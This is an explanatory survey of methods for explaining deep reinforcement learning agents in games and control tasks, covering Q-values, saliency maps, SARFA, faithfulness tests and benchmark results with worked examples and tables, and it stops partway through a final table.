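# Explaining the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning agents in games and control tasks

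## Deep reinforcement learning agents and the questions asked about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road, collects numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Nobody writes down the reasons for its choices, and reading through the numbers does not reveal them.

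Explainable reinforcement learning looks for the reasons behind an agent's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the interest in the field to a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which started with programs that label data and later took in agents that act. The motives are mostly practical. Engineers want to catch errors before an agent drives a car or runs a power grid, and to find the fault if something goes wrong. Sometimes people also want to learn a good strategy that an agent has found and no human player had thought of.

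### A game with five squares

An example game has five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a counter that starts on square 2. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point, and square 5 holds a treasure worth 10. Each turn the agent moves the counter one square left or right, and the game ends when the counter reaches the coin or the treasure.

The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the number of the square. The *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is what a single move earns, which is 0 unless the counter lands on the coin or the treasure. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, such as "always go right". An *episode* is one game from start to finish. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probabilities with which one state follows another. Those probabilities are trivial in this game, but nobody knows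 them on a road or in a hospital, so the agent has to learn from what happens.

The agent is trained to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, going right from square 2 earns 0, then 0, then 10, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Going left earns 1 straight away.

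The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy. ("Expects" means only that the agent stores or computes such a number.) For an agent that always goes on to choose the best action, the Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

Where chance affects the next state, the second term is an average over the possible next states. The calculation starts at the end of the game. On square 4, moving right earns 10 and the game stops, so the Q-value is 10. Moving right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on square 3 and 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on square 2, as before. Each step of the calculation involves only one move, so an agent can learn the values from single moves. For example, an agent might currently guess 5 for moving right on square 3 and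 10 for moving right on square 4. It moves right from square 3, earns 0, and compares 5 with 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a learning rate of one half, it raises its guess by half the difference, to 7. Q-learning repeats this update many times.

The discount factor matters more than it might seem. These are the finished Q-values for two settings of it:

| Square and move | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
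| 2, left | 1 | 1 |
| 2, right | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 3, left | 7.29 | 0.3 |
| 3, right | 9 | 3 |
| 4, left | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 4, right | 10 | 10 |

With γ at 0.3, the agent on square 2 takes the coin and leaves the treasure. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting this fault, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, in an agent that seeks treasures worth 10 and 1 on a six-by-six grid. The study would then test which explanation techniques help to fix it. Another planned fault is reward clipping, a common training trick that caps large rewards. If every reward in the five-square game is capped at 1 and γ stays at 0.9, the treasure is worth only 0.81 from square 2, so the agent again takes the coin. An observer could not tell from the move alone which fault to fix.

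### What the network outputs

A table of six Q-values is enough for this game. For an agent that plays Atari from the screen, the table would need a row for every possible image, so a neural network replaces it and estimates values even for images that did not occur in training. Three algorithms appear often in the literature on explanation.

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Training uses a store of past actions to reduce the squared difference between the network's value for an action and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such methods are limited to tasks with a short list of separate actions, such as the positions of a joystick.

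Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly trains a policy network that outputs probabilities over actions. Training raises the probability of actions that did better than the policy's average from that state, and a cap keeps each update small. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) attribute PPO's stability to these small updates and list it among the most widely used methods.

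Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) suits continuous actions such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint. One network, the actor, outputs the action itself. A second network, the critic, takes a state and an action and outputs a Q-value.

These differences determine which explanations a person can compute. A common measure of how much a moment matters is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state. In the five-square game at γ = 0.9, the gap is 7.1 on square 2 and 1.9 on square 4, so a mistake on square 2 lowers the expected return far more. A DQN outputs all the Q-values needed to calculate the gap. A PPO agent has no Q-value for each action, so a person has to estimate them separately or use the action probabilities instead. A DDPG critic can score any steering angle, but the angles are continuous, so a person can't check them all to find the worst. Techniques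 that only alter the input and record the output work on all three. Some explanations need planning before training starts, and Milani and colleagues note that a designer who wants to break a Q-value down by type of reward must split the reward function by then.

### Why an action is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier takes in one picture and outputs one label. If the label is "cat", the evidence for it is in the picture, and the data set records whether it was right.

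Moving right from square 2 of the game earns nothing immediately. The reward that justifies the move arrives two moves later, so even a perfect account of what the agent saw at the time would not explain why the move was worth making. In longer tasks the delay can be hundreds of steps. There is also no data set that records the correct action. Nie and colleagues, who visualised the policy of a swarm of robots in 2019, remarked that such an agent's actions are hard to call right or wrong because no absolute standard exists (reported in Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*). In the game, for example, taking the coin is the best move at γ = 0.3 but a poor one at γ = 0.9, and the designer chooses γ.

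An agent's actions also determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one. If a simplified copy of a driving agent turns left where the original turned right, it ends up on a different road, which may not have appeared in the examples it learned from. Milani and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that imitations of an agent will generalize to new situations.

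The number of actions an agent takes also makes its behaviour hard to explain. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Explaining each action separately produces hundreds of explanations, and someone who reads them all may still miss the plan. Qing and colleagues conclude that, across the field, categories developed for prediction from data fit reinforcement learning badly because they ignore the reward and the policy.

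### Matching a technique to a question

"Why did the agent do that?" can mean several different questions, and techniques that help answer one are often useless for another. The table lists the common questions and the families of techniques used for each.

| Question | Techniques | Form of input | Who typically asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Saliency maps; Shapley values and similar scores | Maps for pixels; scores for sensor values and patient records | Developers, trained operators |
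| Why this action and not that one? | Q-values compared by type of reward | Any, if the designer split the reward | Developers, users |
| What would have changed the action? | Counterfactual states | Pixels or numbers | Users, accident investigators |
| What does the agent expect to happen? | Predicted outcomes and chances of success | Any, given a record or model of the environment | Operators, human teammates |
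| What is it pursuing? | Goals and plans read from inside the network; sub-goals built into the agent | Any, with access to the network | Developers, researchers |
| What rule does it follow overall? | Surrogate policies, such as decision trees | Named numbers; pixels only after conversion into objects | Regulators, safety engineers |
| When will it fail? | Clips of critical moments; influential training experiences | Any | Developers, buyers |

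A *saliency map* is an image that marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. It suits screen inputs, where a viewer can recognise what a bright patch covers, such as an enemy ship. For a list of twelve sensor readings, the map would be only a bar chart, and researchers usually use *Shapley values* for such inputs. A Shapley value is the share of a decision credited to one input, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Neither technique answers the second question. In the five-square game, a map might highlight the treasure for both "left" and "right" without showing that one move is worth 8.1 and the other 1.

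A *counterfactual state* is an altered version of a situation, as close to the original as possible, in which the agent would act differently. Expectations can be stated more plainly, and Milani and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence such as "this action gives an 85% probability of success, against 38% for the other". A program can assemble such a sentence from its record of past episodes. A *surrogate policy* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the agent.

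When an agent works from patient records, its inputs are named measurements that a clinician can read, so scores and trees are natural choices for explaining it. But the agent has usually learned from a fixed file of past treatments. Cheng and colleagues call this offline reinforcement learning and recommend it where live trial and error is expensive or dangerous. A researcher explaining a game agent can alter the screen, restart the game and watch what happens, but can't run the same kind of experiment on a patient.

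A useful explanation depends on the person asking for it as much as on the input. According to Rachum and colleagues, developers want to know why the agent is failing, end-users whether to trust it, and regulators whom to hold accountable. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation built for debugging may not help an end-user judge how far to trust the agent. For example, Cheng and colleagues note that when an explanation highlights pixels, people who do not know the game struggle to see why the marked feature matters. They suggest giving these users short descriptions of strategy in words, and giving developers details of the network's internal workings that lead directly to a repair.

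### Post-hoc or intrinsic, local or global

Nearly all of this literature uses two distinctions, and *TREX* (2026) states both. A *post-hoc* explanation is made for a network after training, while an *intrinsic* explanation comes from a policy designed to be readable, such as a small decision tree that controls the agent. A *local* explanation concerns one decision ("on square 2 it went right because the treasure is worth more"), while a *global* explanation concerns the whole policy ("it goes right from every square").

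An explanation can be classified by both distinctions. For example, a saliency map is post-hoc and local, while a reel of an agent's most important moments is post-hoc and global. Decision trees cause the most confusion because a tree can be either the policy that makes the agent's decisions or a readable imitation of a network that remains opaque. Milani and colleagues note that with imitation methods, a person reads an approximation, not the original policy.

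### Four things to test

In a slightly different version of the game, the agent now sees a picture of the row, and the treasure is at the right-hand end in every training game. After training, the agent goes right. An observer explains this by saying that the agent heads for the treasure.

Most people would accept the explanation that the agent moves towards the treasure, so it has *plausibility*, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. A surrogate policy that follows the rule "move towards the treasure" picks the same action as the agent in every game so far. Its *fidelity*, which is how closely a surrogate matches the agent's actions or predicted values, is therefore 100%. If the agent still moves right after the coin and the treasure swap places, the treasure's position never drove its behaviour, and the explanation lacked *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches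 what actually drives the agent. The explanation also lacked *usefulness*, the measured gain in what a person can do with it, because anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong move.

Authors do not always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Milani and colleagues define fidelity in terms of being faithful, and Cheng and colleagues treat the two under one heading. The terms should be separated because, as in the swapped treasure example, agreement on familiar states does not distinguish two policies that differ only on unfamiliar ones.

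Research on language-processing systems distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. It gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, whose output will sound right with no guarantee of being faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation carries legal weight. People can also mistake plausible explanations for faithful ones with game agents. In one StarCraft II study that Hickling and colleagues review, participants gave flawed explanations of an agent's behaviour because they credited it with human-like motives, such as fear of certain enemies.

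The standard test of faithfulness, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops, then remove those it marks as unimportant and check that little changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead tests predictions, using 41 scenarios that cover why, what-if, counterfactual and plan questions. A language model reads an explanation and derives five claims from it, each predicting what the agent will do if the state is edited in a particular way. The score is the share of claims that come true. A vague explanation could score well because it rules out very little, so the benchmark also rates how much relevant content each explanation contains.

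An explanation's usefulness has to be tested with people, or at least with some user who has a task to do. Satisfaction ratings do not measure it. Gyevnar and Towers propose tasks that have a right answer and fit the question the user asked. Someone who asked "why this action?" should be able to predict the agent's next action, and someone who asked what the agent is working towards should be able to pick its goal from a list. They caution that the question "what would change the action?" cannot test a counterfactual explanation, because the explanation already contains the answer. Rachum and colleagues propose a harder task, repairing a broken agent, and would score each technique by how well the repaired agent performs. They have not yet run the experiments, and a language model that writes code would do the repairs, so a good score would not show whether the technique helps a human engineer.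 *Position* (2026), a checklist for papers on explainability in general, lists faithfulness tests and evaluation with people in the intended setting as separate requirements.

### The field up to 2022, and since

Hickling and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies that applied an explanation technique to a deep reinforcement learning agent, favouring work from the previous three years. They kept 59 studies and sorted them by application.

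| Application | Studies | Prominent techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | 27 | Saliency maps, decision trees |
| Vehicle guidance | 16 | Shapley values, trees, visual methods |
| System control (traffic lights, power, heating) | 7 | Shapley values |
| Robot arms | 6 | Shapley values |
| Mobile networks | 2 | Too few to show a pattern |
| Medicine | 1 | Decision tree that answers why, why not and when |

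Games are the most common setting because a simulated game runs fast, its score can serve as the reward, and its rules are fixed. The choice of explanation technique depends closely on the agent's input. None of the seven system-control studies used saliency maps, because their agents take in sensor readings, not images, which saliency maps need to highlight. The number of these studies published per year rose from 10 in 2019 to 26 in 2021. Only one study is medical, which may be partly due to the selection rules, since Milani and colleagues surveyed the same period and cite work on real healthcare data that is missing from the count.

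Hickling and colleagues list limited user testing among the field's limitations. Only a few of the 59 studies tested their explanations on a group of people, and few of those groups were large enough to support firm conclusions. Most of the agents were also simple, and a decision tree that is easy to read for an Atari game can become too large to read for a harder task.

The field has grown a great deal since. Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023) already covered 189 studies and ten earlier reviews. Newer surveys also devote more space to how people use explanations. Cheng and colleagues describe work that uses explanations to identify the moments that decided an episode, then restarts training from those moments to improve the policy. They also describe attacks that use explanations to choose when to interfere with an agent. Interfering at just 10% of time steps can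 cut the agent's reward substantially, and more faithful explanations make the attacks more effective. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (2025) takes the user's perspective and separates techniques that state a reason explicitly from those, such as saliency maps, that offer cues from which the user must infer one.

Surveys disagree on how to classify these techniques. Milani and colleagues sort them by whether they explain single actions, the influence of training and reward, or long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that some techniques fit two of those classes, and instead sort them by the part of the learning problem they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Cheng and colleagues prefer the categories of features, states, training data and models. The same decision tree therefore appears under different headings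 in different surveys, and a reader looking for a technique does better to start from the question than from the category.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers papers up to 2024. Of the works it classifies, 176 explain whole policies, 90 explain single actions and only 13 explain a sequence of actions, although acting in sequence is what distinguishes these agents from classifiers. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from habits carried over from classifier research. User studies do not seem to have become more common. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 (23%) ran one, compared with 12 of 49 (24%) in the sample that Milani and colleagues drew in 2022, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. The number of papers that compared their technique with another on how well it explains was also 55, so someone choosing between two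 techniques for the same question will often find that nobody has compared them.

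## Finding which parts of the screen drive an action

Saliency maps are a common way to explain agents that play from the screen, and one of the few techniques that researchers have compared in detail with alternatives. An Atari agent typically receives the last few frames, each shrunk to about 84 by 84 pixels. A saliency map gives each pixel a score and shows the scores as patches of colour over the frame. The bright areas are those to which the network is most sensitive. Researchers often call them the agent's "attention", although most of these networks have no separate part that selects where to look.

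### Gradients

The simplest score measures how much an output would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. For an output y, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, and a pixel x, it is the size of the gradient:

Score(x) = |∂y / ∂x|

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, produces the scores for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, so the map takes little compute, but it is noisy. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several gradient methods on Breakout and Seaquest and judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest this is because the changes with the largest effect on the output may have no physical meaning. For example, a faint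 speckle across the screen might shift a Q-value even though no game ever produces one. Guided backpropagation reduces the noise by setting negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, and it gave Rosynski and colleagues their most stable maps.

Grad-CAM works on a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each grid responds to one visual pattern wherever it occurs in the frame. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted the method to A3C, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic on many copies of the game at once. The first step gives each feature map k a weight, which is the average gradient of the action's score h over the Z cells of the grid L:

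α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂h / ∂L(k, cell)

The second step adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and damps the negative values:

Map = ELU( Σ α(k) × L(k) )

The program then stretches the small grid to the size of the screen, which produces a soft blob rather than a sharp outline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the output value and passes it back through the layers, and each neuron j shares its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions q:

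R(i) = Σ over j of [ q(i,j) / Σ q(·,j) ] × R(j)

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Saulières describes a variant that follows only the paths between the most relevant neurons, which gives more compact maps. All of these methods need access to the network's internals.

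### Blurring patches of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues instead change the frame and record how the output responds. Their program makes a blurred copy A of the current frame I, then mixes it in around one pixel with a soft mask M, which is strongest at that pixel and fades within a few pixels of it:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smear and the network has less information about where it is. The score for that location compares the network's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into action probabilities, before and after the blur:

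Score = ½ × Σ over actions of (logit with I − logit with I′)²

Applying the same calculation to the critic's estimate of the return gives a second map, which shows what affects how the agent values its situation. Scoring every pixel in one of their 80 by 80 frames would take 6,400 runs of the network, so they scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and interpolated the rest.

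Blurring a patch of the screen is meant to avoid a problem with the older practice of covering it with a grey square, which adds new edges and a new colour that the network may react to. Unlike the gradient methods, blurring needs no access to the network's inner layers.

### SARFA

The blurring score adds up the changes for all actions, including those the agent did not take, so it can be high for features unrelated to the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, in which the program Stockfish traps the black rook and queen with a bishop move. Removing the white queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so the queen gets a high score although it plays no part in the trap. The paper's method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), keeps only the changes that concern the chosen action.

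The calculation first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(action) = exp(Q(action)) / Σ exp(Q(all actions))

The drop in the chosen action's share when the researcher alters a feature is Δp, which measures *specificity*. The method then leaves the chosen action out, calculates the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. This gives the *relevance* term K, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

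K = 1 / (1 + D)

Score = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either term is low.

For example, an agent in a shooting game has Q-values of 2 for firing, 1 for moving left and 0 for moving right, so it fires. A researcher blurs three parts of the screen in turn. The table shows both scores, calculated from the Q-values. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) did the same with their DQN agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

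| Blurred patch | New Q-values (fire, left, right) | Blurring score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of remaining lives | 0, −1, −2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alien above the ship | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Bullet to the right of the ship | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Blurring the counter lowers all three values by 2. Its blurring score is ½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 6, the highest of the three scores, yet the agent would still fire. SARFA gives the counter 0 because firing's share stays at 0.67. Blurring the alien lowers only the value of firing, whose share falls from 0.67 to 0.21. SARFA ranks the alien first, while the blurring score ranks it last. The chosen action's Q-value drops by 2 for both the counter and the alien, so that drop alone would not distinguish them.

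The bullet example shows a limit of SARFA. Blurring the bullet makes moving right the best action, but the relevance term lowers the bullet's score from 0.59 to 0.48 because the change came from an action the agent did not take. That may be acceptable to someone asking why the agent fired, but someone asking why it did not move right needs the bullet ranked first.

To compare the methods, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA picked out those pieces more accurately than the older methods, and chess players also solved more puzzles with its maps. Huber and colleagues object that agreement with experts measures how plausible a map looks to people, not how faithfully it reflects the agent's decision-making.

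### What the maps have shown in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. They concluded from saliency maps that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a fixed series of moves. As the ball approached, the bright area on the maps covered the agent's paddle and hardly touched the ball. From watching the agent play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Weitkamp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using Grad-CAM. Their agent tracked the ball after 500,000 frames of training, but after at least 40 million frames it relied on one repeated shot and won every game 21–0.

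The maps also exposed faults. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no sensitivity to the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward function and found no penalty for being caught. Rosynski and colleagues had no reason to suspect a fault in their Seaquest agent, which scored more than 3,000 points. But guided backpropagation showed strong, chaotic gradients in the half of the network that estimates the value of the state, and they traced these to two programming errors in how they had connected the layers.

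An area that stays dark on the map is harder to interpret. The Seaquest agent that Weitkamp and colleagues trained kept running out of oxygen, and Grad-CAM showed no strong response on the oxygen bar. They suggest that the agent never connected the bar with the end of the game. But Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM also failed to highlight the bar for their own, much better Seaquest agent, so the missing response may be due to Grad-CAM, and the first agent's repeated deaths are better evidence than the map that it never made the connection.

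Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in this group where the right answer was known. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. This shows that the method can find a strong cue in a known place, but the strategies people read into ordinary maps are much more complicated.

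### Agents' attention and human gaze

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' saliency maps with where expert players look. The gaze data came from people playing Atari games almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look properly. Because agents get into situations that experts avoid, the researchers trained a separate network to predict human gaze for any frame. They then made saliency maps for PPO agents in six games by blurring parts of the frame, and measured how closely these maps correlated with the predicted gaze, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

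The correlation was 0.17 before training, because even an untrained network responds to bright or high-contrast objects, and 0.32 afterwards. Within each game it rose with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81 between the two. Agents trained from different random starting points produced very similar maps (0.92), so chance differences in training do not explain the result. A correlation of 0.32 is still modest. People also keep objects in mind without looking at them, so gaze is an incomplete record of what a player uses.

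The discount factor, γ, changed what the maps highlighted. In Breakout, agents trained with γ at 0.9 were mainly sensitive to the ball, while those trained at 0.9999 were mainly sensitive to the number of remaining lives, which matters only much later. The maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. Agents trained with γ at 0.9 also scored 15% more in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man than those trained with the usual 0.99.

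Guo and colleagues used the comparison with human gaze to sort mistakes into two kinds. They collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps for these frames were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent showed no response to the enemy that a person would watch. This suggests a problem with recognising objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, so the agent was sensitive to the danger and still chose badly, which suggests a problem with the policy. This diagnosis depends on the expert looking at what the agent needs, and the researchers recommend testing such hypotheses by editing the game.

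### Following attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an agent's attention is divided among objects instead of inspecting single maps. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames, used LRP to score the pixels, and added up the scores within each object. This gives a short profile, such as the percentages that fall on the ball, paddle, bricks and score display. Since the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile comes from the network.

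They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: PPO, DQN, A2C (a close relative of A3C) and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that predicts a range of returns). In Breakout, every agent's profile shifted towards the ball and paddle before its score improved. Later, the bricks made up about 60% of the profile in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Score alone does not explain this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached about 400 points.

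The researchers then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. This weakness was visible in the profiles but not in the game scores. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, both of which had little weight in the profiles, had no measurable effect on any agent.

A second experiment added another ball to Pong. Agents still paid some attention to this ball when it earned no reward, and in controlled trials where an agent could reach only one ball, some went for the unrewarded one. Across the versions of the game, agents most often went for the ball that received more of their attention. The main findings held with three other saliency methods. The approach requires someone to label the objects first, and a profile of objects can hide relations between them, such as the distance from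 the ball to the paddle.

### Testing a reading by changing the game

Experiments like the recolouring test are rare. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims were explanations of the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and no obvious experiment could disprove this.

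Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for such claims: *these objects* are salient, so the agent has learned *this representation*, which results in *this behaviour*. A researcher then changes the objects in a way that should leave the representation intact, and checks whether saliency and behaviour still match the claim. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a program can move any object or change any number and the game then draws a proper frame. They trained A2C agents, made saliency maps by gradient, blurring and object-masking methods, and tested three interpretations of the maps.

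Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency is often high around the tunnel, which is usually taken to mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the high saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, and saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and separately mirrored the entire scene. Neither change restored the original pattern. The agent's response depended on where on the screen the tunnel was, so it had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

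In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. This may mean that the agent uses the score to track its position on a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. With object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly identified the display as important, but they gave almost no indication of how the agent used the score or how much a given change would reduce its reward.

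**Enemies in Amidar.** Moving enemies nearer to the player or farther away had little effect on their saliency, although nearby enemies had looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.04. In blurring maps of recorded play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when close, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one of these five correlations remained statistically significant, at −0.13. Most of the apparent effect of distance must have come from something else that tends to occur when enemies are near.

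Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and should not serve as explanations by themselves. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm. They also tested people's interpretations of the maps more than how the maps are computed, because a map can correctly mark a region the agent is sensitive to even when the interpretation is false. A reader shown a saliency map should therefore ask which change to the game would disprove the accompanying interpretation, and whether anyone has made that change.

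### Randomising the network's weights

Another test checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compares the new map with the original after each layer. If the map depends on the learning, it should change. When researchers applied this test to image classifiers in 2018, guided backpropagation produced much the same map for a network with random weights. They compared the method to an edge detector, which traces outlines without learning anything. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this comparison for game agents. The wiring faults they found are some evidence for their view, since an edge detector could not have revealed them.

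Huber and colleagues ran the test on five methods that alter the input, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. Most of the methods passed, but the blurring score changed too little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them barely changed the result. When they kept the blur but scored only the chosen action, the map depended far more on the weights. This supports the criticism behind SARFA that a score summed over all actions picks up general disturbance.

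A pass proves little, because the test only identifies methods that do not work at all.

### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion test applies the standard removal test step by step, covering the pixels that the saliency map ranks highest first. If the ranking is right, the network's output should drop sharply early on. An insertion test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers pixels in the same order, so the output should recover early. A larger area under the recovery curve indicates a better ranking.

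Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is too similar to how these methods make their maps. They covered the frame in either black or random noise, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input. They measured either the Q-value of the original action or its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. In the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man below, "black squares" is the simplest method, which covers one small patch at a time, and RISE covers many random patches at once and averages the results.

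| Cover and output measured | Black squares | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Black, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Noise, Q-value | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Noise, advantage | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

When the cover was black, the black-squares method was best at identifying what affects the Q-value, and SARFA was best at identifying what affects the advantage. SARFA's result fits its design, since subtracting the value of the state removes changes that affect all actions alike. When the cover was noise, both methods did worse than a map of random numbers. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method at identifying what affects the advantage with the noise cover.

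The first row favoured the black squares unfairly, because the test and the method used the same colour. When the researchers made the squares grey, the score with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98 and the score with black fell from 3.08 to 0.32. Blurring is supposed to avoid the choice of a colour, but it also depended on the type of cover. The results varied widely between frames too, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around the 3.08. An insertion score therefore means little unless the author states what covered the pixels and which output they measured.

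### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that alter the input with methods based on gradients. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use gradients to estimate Shapley values, while integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank frame to the real one. The benchmark masks the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and records how often the agent still picks the same action, which should be rare if the map is accurate. It then masks the lowest-ranked pixels, after which the action should usually stay the same. It averages both rates over different amounts of masking.

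| Method | Breakout, important pixels masked (lower is better) | Breakout, unimportant pixels masked (higher is better) | Pong, important pixels masked | Pong, unimportant pixels masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
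| Blurring | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

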